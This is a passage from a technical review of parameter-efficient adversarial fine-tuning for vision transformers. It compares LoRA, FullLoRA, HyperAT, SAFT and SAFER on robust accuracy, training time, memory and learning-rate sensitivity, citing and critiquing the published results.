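If so, the comparison changes several things at once. LoFT was trained on adversarial examples of the labelled task during fine-tuning, and the DynACL baseline was not. With full adversarial fine-tuning, DynACL reached 81.84% clean and 50.54% robust accuracy. Against those figures, LoFT's lead would shrink from 6.0 to 1.5 points in clean accuracy and from 13.4 to 7.9 points in robust accuracy. LoFT would still take less time, because the fine-tuning would add to DynACL's 29.4 hours.

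The comparison also depends on the attack. DynACL's 45.04% was measured under AutoAttack, and the same model scored 48.40% under PGD-20. The LoFT abstract reports 58.44% without naming an attack or a backbone. If that figure comes from PGD-20, LoFT's lead shrinks by about three more points. If it comes from AutoAttack at 8/255, it is well above what later studies obtained on CIFAR-10 with either LoRA or full fine-tuning of a much larger network than ResNet-18. The result therefore needs confirmation before being treated as typical of low-rank adversarial training.

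Most of the time saved probably comes from moving adversarial training from pre-training to fine-tuning. The attacks account for 20 of the 24 units of computation in each DynACL training step, so the same pre-training run without them would take roughly five hours instead of 29.4. LoFT's total would then include more than four hours for adversarial fine-tuning, so LoRA itself may have saved very little time.

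Fu and colleagues also present LoRA as a way to avoid catastrophic forgetting. Higher accuracy on CIFAR-10 is not evidence that it does, because that accuracy measures how well the model learned the new task, not how much it retained from earlier training.

### FullLoRA and the layer-norm mismatch

Yuan and colleagues asked why LoRA falls short of full adversarial fine-tuning. They trained two copies of ViT-B, a vision transformer with 85 million weights, on CIFAR-10, one normally and one adversarially, and compared the average size of the weights in each layer. The largest differences were in the layer norms, particularly those before the attention and feed-forward blocks. A layer norm takes the vector for one image patch, subtracts its mean, divides by its standard deviation, and then applies a learned scale and offset to each coordinate.

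LoRA normally leaves these values frozen. Yuan and colleagues therefore place a new, trainable layer norm in front of each LoRA correction and call the result LNLoRA:

$$h = W_0x + BA\left(\alpha \odot \frac{x - \mu(x)}{\sigma(x)} + \beta\right)$$

Here μ(*x*) and σ(*x*) are the mean and standard deviation of the input vector, α is the new scale, β is the new offset, and ⊙ multiplies coordinate by coordinate.

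The formula divides the correction by σ(*x*), which adjusts it to the size of each input, and adds a constant offset of *BA*β. The new scale α adds no flexibility, since multiplying each coordinate by α has the same effect as rescaling the columns of *A*. The correction still has at most *r* directions, and the formula does not remove the mismatch directly because the frozen matrix $W_0$ still receives the output of the old layer norm. Training the original layer norms alongside plain LoRA would address the mismatch more directly, but training only the layer norms gave just 35.64% clean accuracy and 20.97% under AutoAttack.

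FullLoRA puts these modules in more places than usual. Plain LoRA corrects the query, key and value matrices in the attention block and the two matrices in the feed-forward block. In each of ViT-B's 12 layers, three of these five matrices are 768 × 768 and two are 768 × 3,072 in one orientation or the other. With rank 32, the corrections contain

$$12 \times 32 \times (3 \times 1{,}536 + 2 \times 3{,}840) \approx 4.72 \text{ million}$$

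trainable numbers, or 5.5% as many as the network has weights. FullLoRA also corrects the patch embedding, which turns image patches into vectors at the start of the network, and the classification head at the end. With the new layer norms, the total rises to only 4.85 million.

The ablation adds these parts one at a time on CIFAR-10. The table gives accuracy in per cent and the time to train for 40 epochs on one RTX 3090 graphics card.

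| Trained part | Clean | AutoAttack | Hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| All weights | 82.83 | 48.26 | 11.17 |
| LoRA in attention and feed-forward blocks | 84.11 | 45.13 | 8.10 |
| The same, plus the head | 84.36 | 45.59 | 8.17 |
| The same, plus the patch embedding | 84.21 | 45.67 | 8.18 |
| The same, plus both | 85.55 | 46.26 | 8.23 |
| FullLoRA (both, with layer norms) | 87.12 | 46.94 | 8.38 |

FullLoRA gains 1.8 points over LoRA under AutoAttack, 1.1 from the extra locations and 0.7 from the layer norms. Over five runs, FullLoRA averaged 87.16% clean and 46.97% robust accuracy, with a standard deviation of 0.09 points for robust accuracy. The 0.7-point gain from the layer norms is therefore probably not noise, at least in this setup.

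Yuan and colleagues think LNLoRA moves the network closer to the fully fine-tuned one, and the distances they measured between the weights support this. But to measure those distances, they folded the new layer norms into the original ones, which produces a slightly different network, so the ablation is better evidence that the new layer norms help.

FullLoRA closed 53% to 66% of the robustness gap between LoRA and full fine-tuning on five datasets. Imagenette is a ten-class subset of ImageNet. Each cell shows clean accuracy, then accuracy under AutoAttack.

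| Dataset | Full fine-tuning | LoRA | FullLoRA |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 82.83 / 48.26 | 84.11 / 45.13 | 87.16 / 46.97 |
| CIFAR-100 | 61.02 / 27.49 | 63.91 / 22.53 | 61.23 / 25.80 |
| TinyImageNet | 44.79 / 22.07 | 45.12 / 18.42 | 45.25 / 20.80 |
| Imagenette | 93.40 / 67.60 | 94.00 / 60.00 | 93.48 / 64.02 |
| ImageNet | 73.82 / 47.39 | 73.84 / 42.32 | 73.98 / 45.17 |

On ImageNet, the three methods had almost the same clean accuracy, and FullLoRA was 2.2 points less robust than full fine-tuning. All the models started from weights pre-trained on ImageNet, so this test measured how well each method adds robustness to a task the network had already learned. Those weights came from training with labels, so none of these results concern self-supervised models. The stated budget is 8/255 for all attacks, while many ImageNet studies use 4/255.

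Yuan and colleagues also checked for obfuscated gradients, a fault that makes a model look robust because PGD can't find a useful direction. ZOO avoids the problem by estimating gradients from the model's outputs. BPDA handles defences with steps that block gradients by replacing those steps with smooth approximations during the backward pass. The ViT-B results on CIFAR-10, in per cent, were:

| Attack | Full fine-tuning | LoRA | FullLoRA |
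|---|---|---|---|
| PGD-20 | 52.85 | 49.96 | 51.50 |
| BPDA | 49.63 | 45.71 | 47.65 |
| ZOO | 61.38 | 56.79 | 59.46 |
| AutoAttack | 48.26 | 45.13 | 46.97 |

ZOO succeeded less often than PGD against FullLoRA. It would probably have succeeded more often if FullLoRA only masked gradients. BPDA adds little as a test here because gradients already pass through every part of FullLoRA. AutoAttack is the hardest of the four tests, and the three methods rank in the same order under each attack.

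### Do other groups get the same result?

Two later papers re-ran LoRA and Yuan and colleagues' method on CIFAR-10 with ViT-B: *Hyper Adversarial Tuning for Boosting Adversarial Robustness of Pretrained Large Vision Models* (Lv, Cao and colleagues, 2024) and *Sparse Fine-Tuning for Parameter-Efficient Adversarial Training* (Wang, Ding and Wang, 2026), which proposes SAFT. Each cell again gives clean accuracy, then accuracy under AutoAttack.

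| Experiment by | Full fine-tuning | LoRA | FullLoRA or LNLoRA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yuan and colleagues | 82.83 / 48.26 | 84.11 / 45.13 | 87.16 / 46.97 |
| Lv and colleagues | 87.22 / 48.55 | 87.87 / 47.25 | 87.62 / 47.14 |
| Wang and colleagues | 85.04 / 41.16 | 79.51 / 38.63 | 79.59 / 39.07 |

All three groups found LoRA less robust than full fine-tuning, by 1.3 to 3.1 points. The advantage of the added layer norms is much less consistent. In Lv and colleagues' experiment, FullLoRA beat LoRA by 2.3 points under PGD-20 but was 0.1 points worse under AutoAttack, a stronger attack. Wang and colleagues found a gain of only 0.4 points under AutoAttack. On Swin-B, another vision transformer, they measured 29.85% with LoRA and 29.84% with LNLoRA.

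LoRA also did much worse on clean images in Wang and colleagues' experiment than in the other two. A low learning rate may have left the low-rank updates undertrained, since Wang and colleagues list a single rate of 0.04, far below the 5 that Yuan and colleagues used for LoRA. But Lv and colleagues got good results with a rate of 0.1, so the learning rate can't fully explain the gap. The comparison shows that setup can change LoRA's robust accuracy by more than eight points, several times the difference between LoRA and its variants.

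### HyperAT: generating the LoRA weights

Lv and colleagues tried to improve on LoRA by combining ordinary PGD training with three adversarial training methods that use different losses. TRADES penalises differences between a model's predictions on clean and attacked images, MART gives more weight to images that the model misclassifies, and DKL uses a modified version of a standard measure of the difference between two predictions.

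Their method, HyperAT, does not store a separate *A* and *B* for each form of training. A hypernetwork, which is a network that outputs the weights of another network, generates them. Its input combines three learned vectors that identify the training method, the layer and the position within the layer. A small network turns these into one vector ν, and two shared matrices produce the LoRA weights from it:

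$$A = W^A \nu, \qquad B = W^B \nu$$

For each batch, HyperAT picks one adversarial training method at random, uses a hypernetwork to generate LoRA weights for that method, and attacks the resulting model. The loss then updates the hypernetwork, while nearly all the original weights stay frozen. All methods and layers share the hypernetwork, so training on one method's loss can affect the LoRA weights generated for the others. After training, HyperAT merges the four methods' LoRA weights in equal proportions. A variant called HyperAT+ instead learns how much each method should contribute in each layer, using seven short iterations.

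The main results on CIFAR-10 with ViT-B are below, in per cent.

| Method | Trained weights | Clean | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full fine-tuning, PGD training | 85.15 million | 87.22 | 48.55 |
| Full fine-tuning, DKL | 85.15 million | 85.11 | 49.21 |
| LoRA, PGD training | 9.36 million | 87.87 | 47.25 |
| LoRA, DKL | 9.36 million | 83.45 | 50.40 |
| Separately trained LoRAs, merged | – | 88.76 | 46.70 |
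| HyperAT | 18.26 million | 85.54 | 50.29 |
| HyperAT+ | 18.26 million | 85.96 | 50.47 |

HyperAT was 1.7 points more robust than full fine-tuning with PGD training. Lv and colleagues report an improvement over PGD training of about 7–8%, but on CIFAR-10 this figure seems to be the sum of the differences in clean accuracy and in accuracy under each of three attacks.

The choice of loss explains much of HyperAT's gain. Plain LoRA with DKL reached 50.40% under AutoAttack, slightly above HyperAT, with about half as many trained weights. HyperAT's clean accuracy was 2.1 points higher. However, the shared hypernetwork seems to matter for merging. When Lv and colleagues trained the LoRA corrections separately and then merged them, the result was 3.6 points less robust than HyperAT.

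On ViT-L, a network with 302 million weights, HyperAT+ reached 88.99% clean and 51.04% robust accuracy. Full fine-tuning with DKL was about equally robust at 51.13%, but its clean accuracy was only 84.02%. HyperAT+ also improved on full PGD training by 5.5 points under AutoAttack on Imagenette and by 1.7 on CIFAR-100.

Lv and colleagues argue that HyperAT saves time because it learns four methods in the 40 epochs that each would need alone. This saves time only for someone who would otherwise train all four. A developer who wants one robust model could train LoRA with DKL for 40 epochs and get nearly the same robustness.

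Lv and colleagues list 9.36 million trained weights for LoRA at rank 16, but rank-16 updates to the five matrices they name should contain about 2.36 million, a quarter as many. They count 87.51 million trained weights for *AutoLoRa*, slightly more than in all of ViT-B. In their test, *AutoLoRa*'s robust accuracy was 46.44%, lower than plain LoRA's.

### Why the measured times disagree

Yuan and colleagues needed 8.39 hours for FullLoRA and 11.17 for full fine-tuning, a saving of 25%. On ImageNet, with four graphics cards, the times were 153 and 207 hours. Wang and colleagues measured the opposite on one RTX 4090:

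| Method | Seconds per step | Hours for 40 epochs | Peak memory (GiB) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full fine-tuning | 1.118 | 4.86 | 6.55 |
| LoRA, rank 32 | 1.629 | 7.08 | 6.13 |
| SAFT | 1.114 | 4.84 | 5.58 |

SAFT trains selected individual weights of the original network, so it adds no modules. (The hours are extrapolations from the time per step.)

The disagreement may come down to how each group programmed the attack. For a weight matrix, the forward pass takes one large matrix multiplication. The backward pass takes one more to get the gradient for the layer's input and another to get the gradient for the weights. PGD needs only the input gradient, but a simple implementation also computes the weight gradients at every attack step and then throws them away. If each multiplication counts as one unit, ten-step PGD and the final update cost the following:

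| Backbone | Attack skips weight gradients | Attack computes them |
|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 10 × 2 + 3 = 23 | 10 × 3 + 3 = 33 |
| Frozen, ignoring the LoRA modules | 10 × 2 + 2 = 22 | 22 |

Freezing the backbone saves about 4% of the computation if the attack code already avoids computing unneeded weight gradients, and 33% if it doesn't, because software automatically skips those gradients for frozen weights.

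Yuan and colleagues' times closely fit the 33% case. When they trained only the patch embedding, which has about 40,000 weights, 40 epochs took 7.42 hours, or 66% of the time for full fine-tuning, close to the estimated 67%. On Imagenette, the share was 68%. Their full fine-tuning run probably computed weight gradients that the attack didn't need. Without them, it would have taken about 7.8 hours by this estimate, so FullLoRA, at 8.39 hours, would have been slightly slower than full fine-tuning instead of faster. This is an inference from the timings, and running both methods with the same efficient attack code would test it directly.

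Efficient attack code would also explain why freezing weights saves so little in Wang and colleagues' measurements, but it doesn't explain why LoRA was so much slower than full fine-tuning. Rank-32 corrections add only about 5.5% to the arithmetic in the forward pass. But each correction takes two thin matrix multiplications and an addition, so the 60 corrected matrices in ViT-B add 120 multiplications to every forward pass, and more to every backward pass. Graphics cards handle many small operations less efficiently than a few large ones, and ten-step PGD runs these passes eleven times per batch. The images were also small, at 65 vectors each, so any fixed overhead takes up a larger share of the running time.

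Plain LoRA can avoid most of this overhead. The weights don't change during the attack, so a program can add *BA* to $W_0$ once, run all the PGD steps on the combined matrix, and separate the two again for the update. The combined matrices would use some extra memory. LNLoRA can't combine the matrices this way because its layer norm depends on the input. For the same reason, FullLoRA can't merge its corrections into the network after training as plain LoRA can, although Yuan and colleagues consider the extra overhead negligible.

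The number of trained weights is a poor predictor of training time. Aurora, another parameter-efficient method that Yuan and colleagues tested, trains only 90,000 weights but took 11.48 hours, slightly longer than full fine-tuning, because it needs many extra matrix multiplications. UniPELT trains 11.4 million weights and took 13.11 hours.

Reducing the computation needed for the attack saves far more time. AGAT speeds up adversarial training of vision transformers by using the network's attention to choose image patches to discard. On CIFAR-10, it cut the time for full fine-tuning from 11.17 to 5.76 hours, and combining it with FullLoRA cut it further to 3.93 hours. The combination was less robust, however, with 41.03% accuracy under AutoAttack, about six points below FullLoRA alone, although its clean accuracy rose to 89.47%.

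### Memory and storage

LoRA saves memory more reliably than time. In 32-bit precision, full fine-tuning stores 4 bytes for each weight, 4 for its gradient and 4 for each running value the optimiser tracks (one per weight for SGD with momentum, two for Adam). LoRA freezes the original weights, so each needs only the 4 bytes for the weight itself.

For ViT-B with SGD and momentum, this comes to 0.95 GiB for full fine-tuning and 0.37 GiB for LoRA, a difference of 0.58 GiB. Wang and colleagues measured a smaller difference in peak memory, 0.42 GiB or 6% of the total, probably partly because the LoRA modules produce intermediate results of their own. SAFT saved 0.97 GiB, which is more than the gradients and momentum of its frozen weights would occupy, so part of the saving must come from elsewhere in the implementation.

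Most of the memory in this test held activations, the intermediate results that the backward pass needs. Many of these must still be kept with LoRA, because the gradient for *A* depends on the layer's input *x*, just as the gradient for a full weight matrix does. *x* therefore has to be stored for every corrected matrix. The memory that activations take also depends on the batch size and the number of patches in each image, which LoRA doesn't change.

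The memory saving matters more in larger networks, because a transformer's number of weights grows with the square of its width, while its activations grow only in proportion to the width. Wang and colleagues calculate that full adversarial fine-tuning of a network with 3 billion weights would need 44.7 GiB for weights, gradients and Adam's running averages. A LoRA correction with 5.5% as many trainable weights would reduce this to about 14 GiB. At that size, LoRA could allow training on a graphics card that is too small for full fine-tuning, even if each step takes longer.

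Storage savings don't depend on how the attack is implemented. A fully fine-tuned ViT-B takes up about 341 MB, and a FullLoRA correction 19 MB. Robust versions for ten tasks would take up 3.4 GB as separate models, or about 0.53 GB as one shared backbone with ten corrections.

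## Which parameters need updating, and how many?

Training about 1% of a vision transformer's weights gives most of the robustness of full adversarial fine-tuning, provided those weights are in the right places. Raising the share to 5% adds only one or two points of robust accuracy. The 5% figure is common in this field because it follows from a common choice of rank, not because anyone measured how many weights need training for robustness. It is still unclear whether training a scattered set of individual weights works better than a low-rank update (LoRA). The main evidence for scattered weights seems to come from training both methods at the same learning rate, which may have been far too low for LoRA.

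### Where the 5% comes from

A transformer layer of width *d* has about 12*d*² weights, with 4*d*² in its attention block and 8*d*² in its feed-forward block. LoRA trains *r* numbers for each input and each output of every matrix it corrects. Software often stores the query, key and value weights as one matrix with *d* inputs and 3*d* outputs, so the correction to this matrix has 4*dr* numbers. The attention block's output matrix adds 2*dr*, and the two feed-forward matrices add 5*dr* each. The share of the layer's weights is therefore

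$$\frac{16dr}{12d^2} = \frac{4r}{3d}$$

In ViT-B, which is 768 wide, rank 32 means 393,216 trained numbers per layer, which gives plain LoRA's 5.5% share of the network. (Correcting query, key and value separately and leaving out the output matrix gives the same total.)

The share of parameters trained would be 1.4% at rank 8. At rank 32, it would be 4.2% in a network 1,024 wide and 11% in one 384 wide. Two papers that both report training "5%" of parameters may therefore use quite different ranks.

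### More rank or better places?

Yuan and colleagues tested FullLoRA at four ranks on CIFAR-10 with ViT-B, along with several other ways to train a small part of the network. Accuracy is in per cent.

| Trained part | Trained weights (millions) | Clean | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patch embedding | 0.04 | 41.14 | 15.13 |
| Layer norms | 0.04 | 35.64 | 20.97 |
| Aurora | 0.09 | 76.09 | 39.87 |
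| FullLoRA, rank 8 | 1.27 | 84.52 | 45.10 |
| FullLoRA, rank 16 | 2.46 | 85.93 | 45.82 |
| FullLoRA, rank 32 | 4.85 | 87.12 | 46.94 |
| FullLoRA, rank 64 | 9.62 | 86.82 | 47.12 |
| LoRA, rank 32 | 4.72 | 84.11 | 45.13 |
| UniPELT | 11.42 | 84.63 | 44.63 |
| All weights | 85.15 | 82.83 | 48.26 |

Raising the rank from 8 to 64 requires almost eight times as many weights and adds 2.0 points of robust accuracy. The last doubling, from 32 to 64, adds only 0.2 of those points, little more than the variation between runs. FullLoRA at rank 8 matches plain LoRA at rank 32 with about a quarter of the weights, so its extra locations and layer norms helped about as much as quadrupling the rank.

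The very small updates differ even more. Layer norms only rescale and shift features, and the patch embedding affects only the network's first step, so training either one alone leaves the large matrices that combine features unchanged. Aurora adapts the network's weight matrices through a compact tensor factorisation. It trains about twice as many weights as layer-norm or patch-embedding training, yet its robust accuracy is 19 points higher than that of layer-norm training. UniPELT trains more than twice as many weights as LoRA and is slightly less robust. At these sizes, the form and location of an update matter more than its number of weights.

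Experiments on language models provide some evidence about which part of each layer to update. *LoRA Without Regret*, from the AI company Thinking Machines, compared LoRA on the attention matrices at rank 256 with LoRA on the feed-forward matrices at rank 128. Both versions trained about 250 million weights, but the feed-forward version learned better. Yuan and colleagues always corrected both blocks together, so their results don't show whether the same holds for robustness.

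The rank sweep may also understate how well some ranks can perform, since Yuan and colleagues give only one learning rate for FullLoRA. *Learning Rate Scaling across LoRA Ranks and Transfer to Full Finetuning* (2026) reports that the best learning rate either stays roughly constant across ranks or falls in inverse proportion to rank, depending on LoRA's starting values and scaling factor. In the second case, a rate that suits rank 32 would be too low for rank 8 and too high for rank 64.

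### SAFT: selecting individual weights

To choose which weights SAFT trains, Wang and colleagues first run adversarial training for one epoch and record the size of each weight's gradient. The score for weight $\theta_i$ is

$$s_i = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\left[\,\left|\frac{\partial L(\theta, x+\delta, y)}{\partial \theta_i}\right|\,\right]$$

where δ is the PGD perturbation against the current network. SAFT then ranks the weights in the attention and feed-forward matrices by this score and keeps the top 5%, which Wang and colleagues call robustness-critical parameters. A mask *m* has the value 1 for these weights and 0 for all others. The main training run lasts 40 epochs and uses the update

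$$\theta \leftarrow \theta - \eta\,(m \odot \nabla_\theta L)$$

where η is the learning rate. The other weights keep their pre-trained values, and the mask stays the same throughout.

Because the score uses absolute values, a gradient that alternates between +3 and −3 counts as much as one that is always +3. The score therefore measures how large the adversarial loss gradient is for a weight, but not whether the gradient keeps the same sign.

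In ViT-B on CIFAR-10, the top 5% of weights carried 67.7% of the total gradient size. Their gradients were, on average, about 40 times as large as those of the remaining weights. The share was 61.9% on CIFAR-100 and 63.6% on TinyImageNet, but only 43.2% in ResNet-50, a convolutional network. Wang and colleagues conclude that robustness depends on a sparse set of weights. Gradients may be just as concentrated in ordinary training, so the same measurement there would be a useful comparison.

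For the "5%" setting on ViT-B, Wang and colleagues list 3.1 million trained weights, or 3.6% of the network. Training 5% of the matrices SAFT searches would mean about 4.2 million weights, which doesn't match the listed count. Both numbers are below LoRA's 4.7 million, so SAFT trains fewer weights either way.

The main results are below. Each cell shows clean accuracy, then accuracy under AutoAttack, in per cent.

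| Network and dataset | Full fine-tuning | LoRA | SAFT |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B, CIFAR-10 | 85.04 / 41.16 | 79.51 / 38.63 | 82.55 / 41.61 |
| ViT-S, CIFAR-10 | 83.09 / 40.53 | 75.57 / 34.97 | 78.13 / 38.47 |
| Swin-B, CIFAR-10 | 72.00 / 35.92 | 67.29 / 29.85 | 67.37 / 33.20 |
| ViT-B, CIFAR-100 | 64.14 / 22.58 | 60.78 / 19.76 | 62.60 / 21.80 |
| ViT-B, TinyImageNet | 58.82 / 14.92 | 55.53 / 4.89 | 54.40 / 14.34 |

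SAFT was more robust than LoRA in all five comparisons, and more robust than full fine-tuning in one, by 0.45 points. Wang and colleagues suggest this may be because training fewer weights reduced robust overfitting. With the MART loss instead of ordinary PGD training, SAFT was 4.2 points less robust than full fine-tuning under AutoAttack.

LoRA may have been at a disadvantage on ViT-S. Wang and colleagues list 1.1 million trained weights for it, but rank-32 updates in a network of width 384 should have about 2.4 million. Either the rank was lower than stated or LoRA updated fewer matrices.

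All the backbones learned from labelled ImageNet photographs, so these results don't show whether SAFT would select equally useful weights in a self-supervised model.

Varying the share of selected weights in ViT-B made little difference:

| Selected weights | Clean | PGD-20 | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 81.51 | 43.71 | 40.82 |
| 3% | 81.56 | 43.88 | 41.20 |
| 5% | 82.55 | 44.41 | 41.61 |
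| 7% | 82.66 | 44.71 | 41.68 |
| All | 85.04 | 43.60 | 41.16 |

When updating 1% of the weights, SAFT was within 0.4 points of full fine-tuning under AutoAttack. The sweep doesn't include smaller fractions, so the point at which robustness starts to fall sharply is unknown.

### Are the selected weights specific to robustness?

To test whether the weights their rule selects are special, Wang and colleagues trained four models on the same schedule, updating a different 5% of the weights in each.

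| Selection rule | Clean | PGD-20 |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 52.32 | 11.92 |
| Largest weights | 38.32 | 22.18 |
| Largest gradients on clean images | 54.33 | 25.36 |
| Largest gradients on adversarial images | 82.55 | 44.41 |

The adversarial rule won by a wide margin, but a shared learning rate favours it. For a small step of plain gradient descent, the fall in the loss is approximately

$$\eta \sum_{i \in S} g_i^2$$

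where *S* is the set of trained weights and $g_i$ is the gradient for weight *i*. A random 5% holds about 5% of this sum on average, so at the same learning rate its first step lowers the loss by only a twentieth as much as full fine-tuning. SAFT picks the weights with the largest adversarial gradients, so it keeps most of the sum. The random subset might therefore do much better with a higher rate. Its low clean accuracy also hints at too little training: Aurora reached 76% on the same task in Yuan and colleagues' experiment with far fewer weights.

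Speed is a less convincing explanation for the poor result with clean gradients. That selection shared 31% of its weights with SAFT's, so it should have kept a fair part of the sum, yet the resulting model was 19 points less robust. This is the best evidence that the adversarial gradients carry useful information of their own.

In a trained SAFT model, setting the selected 5% of weights to zero reduced accuracy under PGD-20 from 44.41% to 6.23%, while zeroing a random 5% reduced it only to 39.86%. Zeroing the selected weights also reduced clean accuracy, from 82.55% to 30.60%. These weights are therefore important for ordinary recognition too, which weakens the argument that SAFT protects pre-trained abilities by freezing everything else. Large changes to a few weights that the whole network depends on could still erase features. Testing the adapted backbone on unrelated tasks would show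 whether they do.

The selection of weights depends little on the attack. Wang and colleagues repeated the selection with PGD-20, PGD-100, AutoAttack and CW-20 (a 20-step attack that uses a different loss), and any two of the resulting sets shared 83% to 92% of their weights. They used the same perturbation budget throughout, so a different kind of perturbation might still lead to different weights.

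Training changes the selection much more. When Wang and colleagues recomputed it during SAFT training, the overlap with the original mask was 96% after one epoch, 56% after ten and 58% at the end, so about two-fifths of the weights with the largest gradients were by then frozen. The overlap also fell to about half during full fine-tuning, so freezing weights is not the main cause. Selecting new weights every few epochs might improve SAFT, but Wang and colleagues did not try this.

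They tested whether the results hold on images from other sources. CIFAR-10.1 is a newly collected test set for the CIFAR-10 classes, CINIC-10 includes ImageNet photographs of those classes, and the sets ending in "-C" contain blurred, noisy or otherwise degraded images. Each cell shows accuracy without an attack, then under PGD-20.

| Test images | SAFT | LoRA | Full fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
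| CIFAR-10.1 | 70.00 / 28.20 | 66.50 / 27.10 | 72.80 / 25.05 |
| CINIC-10, ImageNet part | 59.05 / 24.30 | 56.77 / 23.32 | 60.62 / 22.54 |
| CIFAR-10-C | 68.29 / 27.86 | 65.50 / 26.79 | 69.58 / 25.21 |
| CIFAR-100-C | 43.77 / 12.49 | 41.80 / 11.43 | 43.81 / 11.37 |
| Tiny-ImageNet-C | 17.73 / 2.79 | 16.99 / 0.88 | 19.50 / 2.57 |

SAFT was the most robust of the three on every set, but it beat full fine-tuning by only 0.2 points on Tiny-ImageNet-C. LoRA also beat full fine-tuning on four of the five sets, even though it was two points less robust on the original CIFAR-10 test images. Part of SAFT's advantage on new images may therefore come from limiting the update, regardless of which weights are trained. These tests use the same object classes as the training data, so they don't measure how much the backbone forgot about anything else.

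### SAFER: selecting whole layers

Gopal, Yang and colleagues, in *SAFER* (ICCV 2025), select whole layers instead of individual weights. They look for layers where the adversarial loss is "sharp", meaning that a small change to the layer's weights can raise the loss a lot. Sharp solutions tend to work less well on new data. For a layer with weights $w_i$, the sharpness is

$$\gamma_i = \max_{\|\epsilon\|_2 \le \rho} L_{\text{adv}}(w_i + \epsilon) - L_{\text{adv}}(w_i) \approx \rho\,\|\nabla_{w_i} L_{\text{adv}}\|_2$$

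Here ε is a change to the weights, not to the image, and ρ limits its size. The approximation treats the loss as linear near the current weights, so the change that increases the loss most points along the gradient.

In practice, SAFER selects the layers with the largest adversarial gradients, much as SAFT does for single weights. Wang and colleagues take large gradients as a sign that a weight is critical for robustness, while Gopal and colleagues take them as a sign that a layer is likely to overfit. SAFER's measure also favours large layers, since the norm adds up the gradients of all the weights in a layer.

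SAFER starts with ordinary adversarial training of the whole network. It then selects about 5% of the layers, freezes the rest and repeats the selection every ten epochs. It trains the selected layers with sharpness-aware minimisation (SAM), which first moves the weights a short distance in the direction that raises the loss, calculates the gradient there, and applies that gradient to the original weights. This favours weights that can change slightly without raising the loss much.

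The CIFAR-10 results below use a perturbation budget of 0.03, slightly less than 8/255. Each cell shows accuracy under PGD-20, then under AutoAttack. DeiT-Ti is a small vision transformer.

| Network | All layers, ordinary optimiser | All layers, SAM | SAFER | SAFER with random layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeiT-Ti | 48.10 / 43.62 | 54.45 / 45.12 | 68.50 / 50.12 | 65.46 / 45.38 |
| ViT-S | 50.86 / 46.37 | 52.10 / 48.11 | 68.89 / 50.12 | 64.35 / 46.19 |
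| ViT-B | 52.98 / 49.06 | 53.63 / 51.84 | 71.95 / 53.51 | – |
| Swin-B | 50.19 / 46.89 | – | 53.65 / 52.00 | 49.72 / 44.38 |

For three of these networks, accuracy is at least 18 percentage points higher under PGD-20 than under AutoAttack. ViT-B had 71.95% accuracy under PGD-20 but 53.51% under AutoAttack, so most of its apparent gain disappeared under the stronger attack. Gopal and colleagues argue that gradient masking is not occurring, because attacks transferred from other models succeeded less often than direct ones. That makes severe masking less likely, but PGD-20 still overstates the robustness of these three networks.

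Under AutoAttack, SAFER beat SAM applied to all layers by 1.7 points on ViT-B, 2.0 on ViT-S and 5.0 on DeiT-Ti. Choosing layers by sharpness beat choosing them at random by four to eight points, so the selection seems to help.

This doesn't mean that updating 5% of the layers is enough for robustness, because SAFER first trains every weight adversarially, and the chosen layers can then change every ten epochs. When Gopal and colleagues skipped that first phase, the model learned much more slowly but eventually became competitive with ordinary adversarial training.

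*Improving Generalization of Adversarial Training via Robust Critical Fine-Tuning* (2023) reverses the selection rule. Its method, RiFT (unrelated to Dong and colleagues' RIFT), starts from an adversarially trained network, estimates how much worst-case changes to each module would hurt robustness, and fine-tunes the least critical module on clean images to regain accuracy without losing robustness. RiFT doesn't seem to suit vision transformers. In Gopal and colleagues' tests, it lowered PGD-20 accuracy from 48.10% to 44.32% on DeiT-Ti and from 50.86% to 45.93% on ViT-S.

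### Is low rank the wrong constraint?

Wang and colleagues conclude that the changes needed for robustness are sparse rather than low-rank. Their strongest evidence comes from TinyImageNet, where LoRA's robust accuracy fell to 4.89%, ten points below full fine-tuning. They think low-rank updates become inadequate when a new task is far from the pre-training data. But TinyImageNet is a reduced version of ImageNet, which their backbones had already been trained to classify, so it should be closer to the pre-training data than CIFAR-10.

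LoRA did not collapse in Yuan and colleagues' experiment with the same dataset and the same kind of backbone. It reached 18.42% under AutoAttack, compared with 22.07% for full fine-tuning. Both experiments used rank 32, so low rank alone can't explain the collapse.

Image size is an unlikely explanation. Wang and colleagues used images 64 pixels wide and cut each into 64 patches. Yuan and colleagues list both 64 × 64 and 224 × 244 for TinyImageNet, but their training times suggest they used the smaller size. Full fine-tuning took 22.96 hours for 100,000 TinyImageNet images and 11.17 hours for 50,000 CIFAR-10 images, which is nearly the same time per image. Counting the time on all four graphics cards, ImageNet took almost three times as long per image, as would be expected if each image had about three times as many patches.

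The learning rates differ far more. Yuan and colleagues used a rate of 5 for LoRA, 50 times their rate for full fine-tuning. Wang and colleagues list a single rate of 0.04. If they also used it for LoRA, Yuan and colleagues' LoRA rate was 125 times higher.

LoRA needs a higher rate because it starts slowly. *B* is zero at first, so only *B* changes in the first step. If *G* is the gradient that full fine-tuning would use, that step changes the layer's weights by

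$$BA = -\eta\, G A^\top A$$

Suppose *A* starts with the usual random values, spread evenly between −1/√*k* and 1/√*k* for a layer with *k* inputs. On average, the first step at rank *r* lowers the loss by *r*/(3*k*) times as much as full fine-tuning would at the same learning rate. For rank 32 and 768 inputs, this is 1/72. A ratio of 50 between the two learning rates is therefore reasonable for plain gradient descent without an extra scaling factor.

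In language models, Thinking Machines found that the best learning rate for LoRA is about 10 times the best rate for full fine-tuning, the same ratio that Biderman and colleagues found. Thinking Machines apparently used Adam, an optimiser that partly corrects for small gradients. The company's *lora primer* warns that people often keep their old learning rate by mistake when they switch from full fine-tuning to LoRA.

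A shared rate can even reverse a comparison, as Lee, Ko and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Rate Matters*, show for language models. They fine-tuned Gemma-3-1B on mathematics with LoRA and PiSSA, the variant that starts from the strongest parts of the pre-trained weights. With a batch size of 64, the accuracies were:

| Learning rate | LoRA | PiSSA |
|---|---|---|
| 0.00002 | 9.12 | 13.67 |
| 0.0011 | 19.83 | 15.53 |
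| Best for each method | 20.46 | 20.68 |

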